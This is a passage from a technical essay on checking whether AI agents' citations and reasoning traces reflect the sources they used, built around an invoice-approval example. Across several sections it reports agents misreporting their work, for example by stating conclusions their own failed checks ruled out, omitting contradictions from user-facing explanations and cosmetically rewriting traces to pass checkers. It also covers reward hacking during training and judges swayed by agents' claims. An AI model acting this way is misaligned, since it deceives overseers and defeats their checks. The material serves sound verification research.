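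In this experiment, the cited passages no longer agreed with the claims the model made from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 memory claims, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A simple program that looked for the claimed number in the cited text would have flagged all 35, along with about 13 of the 373 others. The entailment checker still gave the memory claims a higher average score, even though the passages contradicted them. It was probably responding to the shared subject, since a passage about the Seljuk Empire resembles a claim about the Seljuk Empire whatever the dates are. The paper calls this failure structural, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement has to pass. That can't explain a result in which the passages and claims disagreed.

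When nobody has edited the passages, comparing a claim with its cited passage can't show whether the model read the date there or remembered it. Both contain the date 1037 in either case, so a better checker or an exact comparison of the values wouldn't help.

Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages helps show whether it wrote a value from memory, which is more likely if it already favoured that value before seeing any passage. This was the best of the ten kinds of signal that Abbas and colleagues compared, with an average score of 0.79, but it measures what the model knew, not which source it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value unaided for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passage on 191 of them.

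That makes the signal hard to act on. If c is the cost of missing a memory claim divided by the cost of a false alarm, flagging claims is worthwhile only when

share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half the flags are right, and the best result was 45%. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, more than a quarter must be right, and flagging reduced the weighted error total for three of the six models.

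### Moving a citation with four words

The other test leaves the evidence in place and adds irrelevant text. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and required one citation at the end of each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, added them to the end of a retrieved passage the answer had not cited, and ran the model again.

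In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

The planted words moved the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, all of which are based on Wikipedia. They did so for only 2.9% of claims on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and leads to longer answers. A rate measured on one collection of documents is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

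A model might have cited the altered passage without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract a control rate:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage, with the words) − P(cites the passage, without them)

In the main experiment, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most probable next word, so it repeats its original answer. The passage was chosen because that answer did not cite it.

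The control matters much more when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The experimenters selected these passages because the answer cited them, so without the planted words the citation rate was 100%. With the planted words, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like a very strong effect without the control.

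Wallat and colleagues had no such control in their original experiment, which used the 104-billion-parameter model Command R+. They report that the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the answer already cited it for something else. The 55% probably includes many passages that the model would have cited anyway. That is less likely to account for the 57%, because the model had not previously cited those passages.

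Khan and Bhuyan's result doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right passage both times and attached the wrong label the second time. They also acknowledge that the model may have been following its instructions, since the altered passage now contained the words of the claim. They have not checked a sample by hand to see how often this applies. That explanation is weak in the Ledger case, where the fragment breaks off before naming the role. A careful support check would also reject that citation, but it would not reject one that happened to point to a passage containing the right answer.

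### Training for correct answers, sound steps or honest sources

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether rewarding correct final answers also improves citations. They ran their main experiment on three search agents trained with that reward, all from the model they had already tested. Rates for two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The third, R-Search, did slightly worse than the original model on all four datasets, but significantly so only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%).

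The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. That is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions, so the study could have missed a smaller but useful improvement. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches. Still, the lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on whether the agent cited the passage it had used.

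VERITAS, a training method that Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Correctness*, adds a reward for the steps in between. Xu and colleagues divide a search agent's work into reasoning, searches, retrieved information and a final answer, and measure three connections:

- whether each search follows from a need stated in the reasoning before it
- whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of what the search returned
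- whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer

Existing agents did well on the first connection and worse on the second. Search-R1 scored 0.564 for its use of retrieved information on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Another version of Search-R1, trained with an extra reward for correct formatting, got slightly more answers right on the same questions but scored 0.236 for its use of retrieved information. It often went straight to its next search without discussing what it had just retrieved.

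In the most accurate version of VERITAS, the reward was

R = R_answer + 0.05 × R_evidence

where R_answer is 1 for a correct answer and R_evidence comes from a model trained to judge the second connection. Across seven benchmarks, the score for using retrieved information rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and the share of correct answers from 43.1% to 44.7%.

The timing of the evidence reward mattered. Xu and colleagues phased it in after a first pass through the training data in which they rewarded only answers. When they included it from the start, the evidence score reached 0.766 but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the agent learns to score well on the measure at the expense of the task.

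These results show that training can improve the written steps without making answers less accurate. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the steps determined the answers, since they never altered a document or a step to see what would change. The reward model used in training also scored the trained agents in the final comparison, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. However, the model agreed with a human judge on 91 of 100 examples.

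In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models for provenance directly. They gave models a question with a suggested answer, a passage or a tool result, then asked the question four more times without this extra information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to when it was present, but in at most one of the four repeats. Each response also had to end with a line stating what the answer relied on, which they compared with the test result.

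Each model's score was the average of two shares, the share of influential items it credited and the share of other items it correctly left out, so guessing gives 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Most of them rarely mentioned a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference.

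Zhou and colleagues then corrected the final lines to match the test results and trained four open models on them. Scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning worked less well, because the acknowledgement never appeared in the final answer.

The method has gaps that matter for agents. When two sources disagreed and the one that influenced the model was another AI's answer, the two trained Qwen3 models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases. The questions had short answers, and the trained models were small. Even so, a reward or training target based on where an answer came from seems to improve attribution much more than one based only on whether the answer is right.

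### When support is enough

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that back up a claim from sources that helped to produce it. Whether a delivery note backs up the claim "the goods arrived" depends on the note and the claim, not on which model wrote the claim or what the model was computing at the time.

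There is a strong argument for not worrying about provenance when the aim is a decision that the data support. For example, a company wants to pay for goods it ordered and received. If the order value is within the tolerance, the delivery note is genuine and a full search finds no duplicate, the payment is due even if the agent would have approved it regardless. Similarly, if a person guesses a total and then finds the same total in the ledger, the figure is confirmed. Agreement between a model's memory and a document can even be extra evidence, provided the model didn't learn the fact from that document.

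*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives some support for this view. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the citation beside them had an average factuality score of 3.47. Claims supported only by a retrieved page that the answer did not cite averaged 3.33, and claims that no retrieved page supported averaged 2.84. Scores differed more by whether any retrieved page supported the claim than by whether the cited page did.

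Requiring provenance can also reward the wrong behaviour. The model that dated the iPhone to 1967 passed the provenance test perfectly, but someone who needs a correct date would prefer the model that ignored the altered passage.

Checking that a cited record supports the claim is not enough if the agent chooses which evidence to present. Suppose the warehouse holds a signed delivery note and a later record showing that half the goods were returned. An agent looking to justify its approval could cite only the delivery note, and the citation would pass the check. The check is enough only if the company's rules specify which records the agent must consult and the software checks all of them.

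### When the origin matters

People often check a sample of an agent's decisions and trust it with the rest. That trust depends on how the agent decides, and supported claims are weak evidence of that. Suppose the company lowers its tolerance from 5% to 3%. An agent that reads the policy will start writing 3%, but one that relies on memory may keep writing 5% and approve an invoice with a 4% gap. Before the change, both agents would have produced the same traces with the same correct citations. A support check would catch the error, but the company may have stopped running it because the agent's record was so good.

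*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text changed models' answers less readily for facts that change regularly than for facts that never change. Memory may therefore be hardest to override for the facts on which it is most likely to be out of date.

Users also can't count on the agent to mention a conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts the models had reliably gotten right. Only about a third of responses pointed out the contradiction. Gemini and the two open models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

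A correct decision is weak evidence of how an agent reached it. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small biomedical agent that judged whether published research supported a claim about how brain cells die. Given two slightly different sets of search scores, the agent reached the correct verdict both times but cited a different sentence each time, and neither sentence supported the claim. The software had confirmed that the agent opened the documents it cited. Repeatable changes of this kind involved only two claims, from cases chosen because the search results differed, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

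Where a claim came from also matters when something goes wrong. Worledge and colleagues point out that a source that supports or refutes a claim does little to explain why the model produced it, so it gives developers little help in correcting the model's behaviour.

Knowing the source of one claim doesn't establish the source of the next. Qwen2.5-7B answered from the edited passage for most of the facts it had already learned, and from memory for the rest. A company that wants to rely on an agent in unseen cases therefore needs to measure how often the agent uses the company's own documents instead of memory. It could lower the tolerance to 3% in a test copy of the policy, run a batch of invoices with 4% gaps, and count the approvals. The altered figure should be plausible, since a strange one would test error detection instead. The company needs this test only for facts that may have been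 in the model's training data, such as common tolerances, tax rates and payment terms.

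## Re-verifying each step against the source data

An agent's decision can be wrong even when a citation matches its claim, because the agent looked up the wrong order or ignored a record that conflicted with its conclusion. Finding such errors requires independent re-verification, which means checking the source data without relying on the agent's account. The checker can be a program, a second model, a person or a combination of these.

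### The procedure

The checker takes the claims in the trace one at a time and works through seven stages:

1. Confirm from the execution record that the action happened.
2. Fetch the source again.
3. Compare numbers, dates and names by code.
4. Where the wording matters, judge whether the source supports the claim.
5. Decide whether the evidence is enough for the inference.
6. Look for relevant data that the trace left out.
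7. Work out the decision again from the verified steps alone.

A claim that fails early still goes through the later stages, because it may be true even if the agent never checked it.

In the original invoice trace, which ended with the approval of 4,180 euros, the delivery step fails at the first stage because the execution record contains no warehouse query.

Next, the checker fetches the sources itself. It takes the order number from the invoice, not from the trace, so it will notice if the agent looked up the wrong order. The order total is 3,800, which doesn't match the agent's 4,000. The checker also runs the warehouse query that the agent skipped and gets a delivery note that reads "2 of 4 pallets received".

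At the fourth stage, a person or a model checks that note against the payment rule. The warehouse confirmed a delivery, but the rule requires the goods to have arrived, and half haven't.

At the fifth stage, the auditor cannot confirm the claim that there is no duplicate, because the agent searched only one month. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a rule for claims that cover many records. One confirmed exception contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every case and that each case conforms. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

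At the sixth stage, the checker searches the rest of the ledger and finds no earlier invoice. The agent's claim was true, although its own search hadn't established it. The checker also asks the warehouse for later records on the same order, in case the other two pallets have since arrived, but the warehouse has none.

At the last stage, the gap in the verified figures is 10%, over the 5% limit, and half the goods are missing, so the company withdraws the approval. Ordinary software should apply the rule, because asking the agent whether its approval still stands is risky. In Khosravi and Huo's tests, agents sometimes reported conclusions that their own failed checks had ruled out.

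If every claim in the case were true, the approval would stand even though the agent skipped the warehouse query. It makes sense to record separate verdicts on the decision and the step, because an agent that skips checks will eventually skip one that matters.

### Confirming that an action happened

The first stage depends on who wrote the record. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. All three records agree for one email. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway shows the delivery, but the approval server has no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim. An auditor with only the agent's log would have seen a confirmation and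 might not have checked further.

*Veritas* (2026), which is unrelated to the VERITAS training method, describes a system that writes checks for agent tasks. When a database can show whether a requirement holds, the check relies on the database, and nothing in the conversation can overturn the result. In one test, an agent had to verify a customer's identity before applying for a credit card on their behalf. The experimenters deleted the call that logged the verification. A rival check also searched the conversation for phrases such as "date of birth", but the *Veritas* check accepted only a database entry as evidence and correctly failed the run.

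For actions that change data, the checker can compare the log with the data in both directions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires every change to have a matching log entry for an approved and executed action, and every such entry to have a matching change. This comparison exposes forged entries and actions that bypassed approval, failed silently, or hit the wrong target. It can't verify the warehouse query, because a lookup changes no data. For lookups, the best evidence is a log kept by the system that answered, or a signed receipt from the software that ran the tool.

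The checks must only read data, so that repeating them does no harm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds that a check needs three possible answers (true, false and unknown), because some systems take time to show an update. If the warehouse database lags by an hour, a checker that gets an empty result should query again later.

### A test of a similar procedure

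*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called Sauron that follows most of these stages. It grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. In one example, a user asked a personal assistant agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replied that it had done so. One criterion required the report's total for Amazon purchases to match the account data. The saved report gave $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved came to $1,832.48.

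In Sauron, a model called the investigator searches the execution record and the final state of the files, then proposes claims, each with the location of its source. A separate component fetches the cited content and rejects the claim if it can't find the source. Code checks exact values, and a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited content checks claims about meaning. The investigator's verdict counts only if verified claims support it.

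Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. A simpler model judge that received the whole execution record at once caught 84% of the faults and flagged 13% of the clean runs, so a judge that has the record still needs to check claims against it carefully.

They also removed parts of Sauron to see which ones mattered, measuring the effect with F1, which combines missed failures and false alarms into a score where 1 is perfect. Without the execution record, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81. Without the verification of claims, it fell by only 0.03, and using a model instead of code to check exact values made no difference. However, exact values were fairly rare in that test, and the model was strong. Accuracy is therefore a weaker reason to use code than the fact that it gives the same result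 every time and doesn't share a model's misreadings.

People wrote Sauron's criteria in advance, but someone checking a trace has to extract the claims first. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. On a benchmark of real agent errors, Sauron located 73% of the marked errors in one set of recordings and 43% in another. Those recordings came without the underlying files, so Sauron could not check them against the source data.

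The wording of a requirement can matter as much as the evidence. In another test, Sauron disagreed with human graders on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion. A company can avoid some of them by writing down in advance whether "delivered" means all the pallets.

### What makes a check independent

An independent check retrieves the data separately from the agent. If the checker reads the excerpt that the agent pasted into its trace, it will repeat any copying error. Calling the same search function as the agent is better, but if that function silently drops old invoices, the checker and the agent will miss the same duplicate. The best method is to query the system that holds the records directly, using identifiers from the original documents.

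The checker should also see only the claim, not the agent's narrative around it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that model judges are swayed by an agent's claims of progress when they see its account of its work. Where possible, the software can withhold even the claim and ask an open question, such as "How many pallets arrived for this order?", then compare the answer with the trace.

Finally, something other than the agent's own model should do the checking. Code is the clearest choice when it can test the claim. Otherwise, a company might use a second model, though it may make the same mistakes as the first.

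### When models make the same mistakes

That hope is only partly justified. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

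Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept it 4.2% of the time. In an experiment with 15 open models, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Replacing one model with one from a different family would therefore cut the 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the family but halving one model's error rate would cut it to 2.9%.

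The measured benefit of switching to a different model family was even less clear. Pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Another method of reading the models' verdicts reversed the order, with 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Both methods used probes on the models' internal activations, not their written answers.

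Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, are more positive about changing families. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check solutions, and measured

gain = (share of accepted solutions that are right) − (share of all solutions that are right)

The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from other models in their family.

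These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge fixed statements that neither model had written. Lu and colleagues had one model judge another's solution, which a judge from the same family may find convincing because it would have reasoned the same way. A model from a different family is therefore a sensible judge of an agent's reasoning, but it gives less protection when both models might misread the same delivery note.

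Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to a support check. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

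Models also tend to make the same mistakes on tests of knowledge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A checker that can read the source should do better than one that relies on memory, so these figures probably overstate the problem of shared errors in re-verification.

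Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. An invoice checker could ask separately whether all the goods arrived and whether any are missing. The method can't detect errors when both models consistently have the facts backwards, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

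### Agents checking their own work

Many agents already check their work before they finish. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that point and ran the official test on it. They then compared the test result with the result of the agent's own check.

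The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs but caught only 61.4% of the wrong ones. When an agent reported a fault, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time. A company should therefore take an agent's report of a fault seriously but treat a report of no fault as weak evidence.

Models seem to have trouble checking their own steps partly because they wrote the text themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same kinds of error in their own output and in text presented as someone else's. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that a model has the knowledge to correct but misses in its own output. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Newer models may do better. If a company has to use the same model as the checker, it should at least start a fresh session and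 present the claim as text from elsewhere.

### DeepHalluBench

Research agents search the web over many rounds and then write a report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, to check both the report and what the agents write along the way. They reconstructed the agents' runs (for commercial agents, from the web pages shown to users) and split the text into single claims. They then checked each claim in two rounds against the recorded evidence.

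In the first round, the checker compares a claim in the final report with the documents it cites, and any other claim with everything the agent has retrieved. It selects up to five relevant passages of 15 sentences each. If a small entailment model is more than 99% confident that a passage supports the claim, the checker accepts it. Otherwise, a larger language model decides.

Claims that fail go to the second round. If a failed claim has a citation, the checker searches all the retrieved documents, not just the cited one. The claim is a misattribution if an uncited document supports it, and a fabrication if no document does. For example, a report might cite page A for a city's population when the figure appears only on page B. In that case, the agent found the figure but credited the wrong page. If no retrieved page contains the figure, the record doesn't show where it came from.

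Intermediate claims often have no citation, and some are plans or reflections. For these, the second round asks whether the claim follows reasonably from earlier claims that passed. If it doesn't, it counts as a fabrication. The total error rate is

(fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims

| Research agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Ignored-evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 |
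| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 |

These rates are for difficult queries. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 because two other agents had made the most errors on them, and made the other 25 unanswerable by changing a detail. A low rate of fabrication doesn't make an agent useful. Salesforce's agent handled 80% of the unanswerable queries correctly but got none of the 25 difficult short-answer questions right.

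The last column measures how much relevant evidence the agent passed over. The checker sorts the retrieved passages into groups with similar content and ranks the groups by relevance to the query. A group counts as used if any passage in it supports one of the agent's claims. Each ignored group receives a penalty:

penalty = (passages in the group) × (less relevant groups that the agent used) / (relevance rank)

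If an agent ignores the most relevant group, which contains three passages, and uses three less relevant groups, the penalty is 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. If it ignores a third-ranked group of the same size and uses one lower-ranked group, the penalty is 3 × 1 / 3 = 1. The final score is the sum of the penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible sum, so Grok's 0.48 doesn't mean that it ignored 48% of the evidence. Salesforce's low score may reflect a narrower search, which left it with less to ignore. The measure also penalises an agent that read a page and rightly dismissed it.

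The agents tended to use information that many pages repeated. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, they ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. A record that contradicts the others, such as a single note about returned goods, will often be in a small group, so the checker has to search for contrary evidence itself rather than choose from what the agent used.

Zhan and colleagues tested the claim checker on two existing benchmarks. It was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, where claims are checked against Wikipedia, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, where they are checked against scientific abstracts. Its 12.7% error rate on scientific claims is about as large as the fabrication rates in the table, so small differences between agents are weak evidence that one fabricates less than another. The checker's instructions are to accept a claim when in doubt, so it probably misses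 some fabrications.

Two annotators also reviewed 20 complete runs, about 8,800 items. They found discrepancies in 71% of the items in the first round and about 4% in the third, after two rounds of corrections to the checker's instructions. Because those corrections were based on the same 20 runs, the checker probably makes more mistakes on new runs.

### Turning steps into formal statements

In some fields, a program can test the logic of an agent's explanation as well as its facts. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, did this for an agent that answers questions about source code. A language model translates the agent's explanation into statements in Datalog, a logic language, such as "variable d has a non-zero value at line 2". A logic program then works out what follows from them. The explanation is correct if two implications hold:

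what the code does ⇒ what the agent claims  
what the agent claims ⇒ the required conclusion

The first task involved 20 bugs in which a program used a variable that had never received a value. A proof required statements showing that the variable had no value at one point, that it passed to another point, and that the program used it there. The agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker proved 18 of these after one attempt at translation and 36 after combining five attempts. It proved at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. It never approved an invalid explanation, but it often failed to prove a valid one because the translation left out a necessary statement.

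In the second task, the agent had to say whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and the checker caught 6 of these errors. In one, the agent assumed from their names that the functions "has_value" and "IsEmpty" were exact opposites. The checker rejected the conclusion because it treats functions with different names as different. It accepted none of the 12 pairs that differed, but its caution also meant that it accepted only 3 of the 8 equivalent pairs.

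Sistla and colleagues tested only the second implication and left the first to future work. Their method can therefore prove that a conclusion follows from the agent's claims, but not that those claims describe the code correctly. In the invoice case, a similar checker would take an order value of 4,000 and a confirmed delivery as given, and prove that the company should pay. Formal checking therefore belongs at the end of the procedure, after the earlier stages have corrected the facts.

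### What re-verification can't catch

Re-verifying a step against the source data won't catch an error in the data itself. Suppose a company agreed to pay 4,100 euros and a clerk entered 3,800. The agent, the code and a second model would all read 3,800 correctly, and the company would reject a valid invoice for 4,100. Only a different source, such as the signed contract, could reveal the mistake.

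The data may also have changed since the decision. If someone raises the order to 4,000 euros the next day, the agent's invented figure will pass the check. If the missing pallets arrive that afternoon, so will the delivery claim. To judge the original decision, the checker needs the records as they stood when the agent made it, which requires a saved copy or a database that keeps old versions. A hash in the citation isn't enough, because the old contents can't be recovered from it. Rules change too, so Zhao requires an auditable claim to name the version of the policy it relies on.

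Sometimes the old record no longer exists. In Zhao's example, the firm lost the server log for the hour of one email when it moved its storage. The auditor can't tell whether anyone approved that email, so the right verdict is "undecidable", even if every other email passes.

Some steps, such as a judgement that a supplier's explanation for a higher price is plausible, have no source record to check against. If a second model reaches a different judgement, that is a good reason to involve a person, but its agreement adds little if both models tend to accept the same kinds of explanation.

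## Repairing a failed trace and stopping the error from spreading

When a check finds a false or unsupported step, the company has to choose how to handle the decision that depends on it. It can correct the step and recompute whatever follows from it, have the agent run the task again, pass the case to a person, or withhold the decision.

### Choosing a response

Correcting and recomputing is the response that takes the least work, and the model doesn't have to write anything. It works when the source contains the right value and the software can identify which later steps used the wrong one. In the original invoice trace, the software replaces the agent's 4,000 with the recorded 3,800, the gap becomes 10%, and the approval becomes a rejection.

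A rerun makes more sense when the bad step affected what the agent did next. An agent that has written "the warehouse confirmed delivery" is unlikely to look for missing pallets, and if only the sentence is corrected, the search still hasn't been done. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents on long tasks. If an action fails because the agent skipped a preparatory step, a local fix is enough. If the agent is following a plan that can't work, it should go back to the last point before the step that committed it to the mistake, because restarting later would keep the mistake and restarting much earlier would discard good work.

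A person should make the decision if records contradict each other or if the failed step is a judgement that no record can settle. That person needs to see the failed step and the records more than a tidied trace, because people who see a trace are more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Withholding the decision is right when evidence is missing and the action is hard to reverse. If the warehouse system is down and the agent can't confirm a delivery, holding the invoice delays payment by a few days, but money paid for goods that never arrived may be impossible to recover. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, covers systems that handle irreversible actions through compensation, a second action that offsets the first. For a wrong payment, that would be a refund request, which the supplier may refuse. But if the agent withholds every doubtful decision, staff will soon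 be processing many invoices by hand.

### Why the failed reasoning has to go

Telling the agent about the fault and letting it carry on often fails. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared continuing with rewinding to an earlier point on long engineering tasks. Their software saves the agent's files and context (the text the model has received and written so far) at each step. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier point, and the software restores the files and context from that point and adds a short note on what went wrong. Starting from the same 50 failed runs, agents that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that continued.

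They then tested the system with parts removed. The full version completed 87.8% of 82 tasks. A version that restored the files but left the abandoned reasoning in the context completed 65.9%. Leaving the changed files in place lowered the figure to 43.9%, and removing the note lowered it to 51.2%.

Restarting a failed task from the beginning can discard correct work. In one task, an agent repaired a software library, then overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. Restarting restored the files but lost the repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. Using AgentRewind to return to the point just before the overwrite kept the repairs and led to a complete solution. However, these agents had feedback from an outside program on which requirement they had failed, and an invoice agent usually won't have that. AgentRewind also restores only files in the agent's workspace,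 so it can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, offer an explanation for why old reasoning does harm. They gave 11 models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. On one set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 20.5% for gpt-oss-20b and from 91.1% to 84.8% for GPT-5, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. In an arithmetic puzzle, solutions written after seeing the wrong draft resembled it more closely than solutions written without it. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not restore their performance on most tasks.

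The tests used problems that strong open models sometimes got wrong, so the drop would be smaller on easy tasks. The strongest models tested also had much less trouble. Still, both studies support starting a fresh session over patching the old one. The new session should receive the verified facts and a brief note of what failed, but not the reasoning that led to the failure.

### Rewriting the trace until it passes

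Suppose a checker rejects the delivery step because no warehouse query supports it, and the software returns the trace to the agent and explains why. The agent relabels the step as a judgement that the goods probably arrived, and the trace passes. This repair is cosmetic because it changes the trace to satisfy the check but leaves the approval in place, even though nobody has asked the warehouse.

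Repeated rewrites make it more likely that a bad trace will pass the checker. If the checker passes 10% of bad traces and the rewrites are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten bad rewrites will pass. Rewrites of the same trace aren't independent, but the agent may also learn from the feedback on each attempt what the checker flags.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of selecting solutions by a judge's preference. A small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself, without seeing the hidden tests that determined whether they worked. With one solution per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. When the software selected the judge's favourite of 16, without any training, the excess grew to 0.588, while the share of selected solutions that worked rose only from 0.27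 to 0.29. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar result with an automatic optimiser, which began imitating the wording that the judge rewarded because that was easier than doing the task more precisely.

Zhou also found a partial remedy, which is to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. On school mathematics, a judge that did this accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, and it made the smallest judge worse on the programming tasks. For an invoice, the judge would calculate the gap from the records before looking at the agent's figure.

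A repair should begin with the source data and end with a newly calculated decision, and the software should log whether the decision changed. If a company repairs hundreds of traces with serious faults and no decision changes, it should suspect that the repairs are cosmetic.

### How SAVER repairs a trace

Yuan and colleagues designed a more disciplined repair loop called SAVER, short for Self-Audited Verified Reasoning. It runs before the agent acts or saves anything to memory:

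1. The model writes four candidate traces under different instructions, such as stating assumptions first or looking for evidence first, so that they are likely to fail in different ways.
2. The software selects two for auditing, based on their quality and on structural features such as the size of the steps and the handling of assumptions.
3. An audit names each faulty step and the kind of fault: a missing assumption, an unmet precondition, an unjustified inference, circular reasoning, a contradiction or an overgeneralisation. It also states a test that the correction must meet.
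4. The model makes the smallest edit that meets those tests.
5. The audit and repair repeat, for up to ten rounds, until the audit flags nothing. The agent then uses the better of the two traces.

The selection in the second stage favours pairs that differ. If s is the structural similarity of two traces, with 1 meaning identical, the probability of choosing them together is proportional to

(quality weight of one) × (quality weight of the other) × (1 − s²)

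Two near-copies therefore have almost no chance of using up both audits. The repair in the fourth stage looks for the trace that minimises

(number of tests still failed) + λ × (size of the change)

where λ sets how strongly the method resists rewriting.

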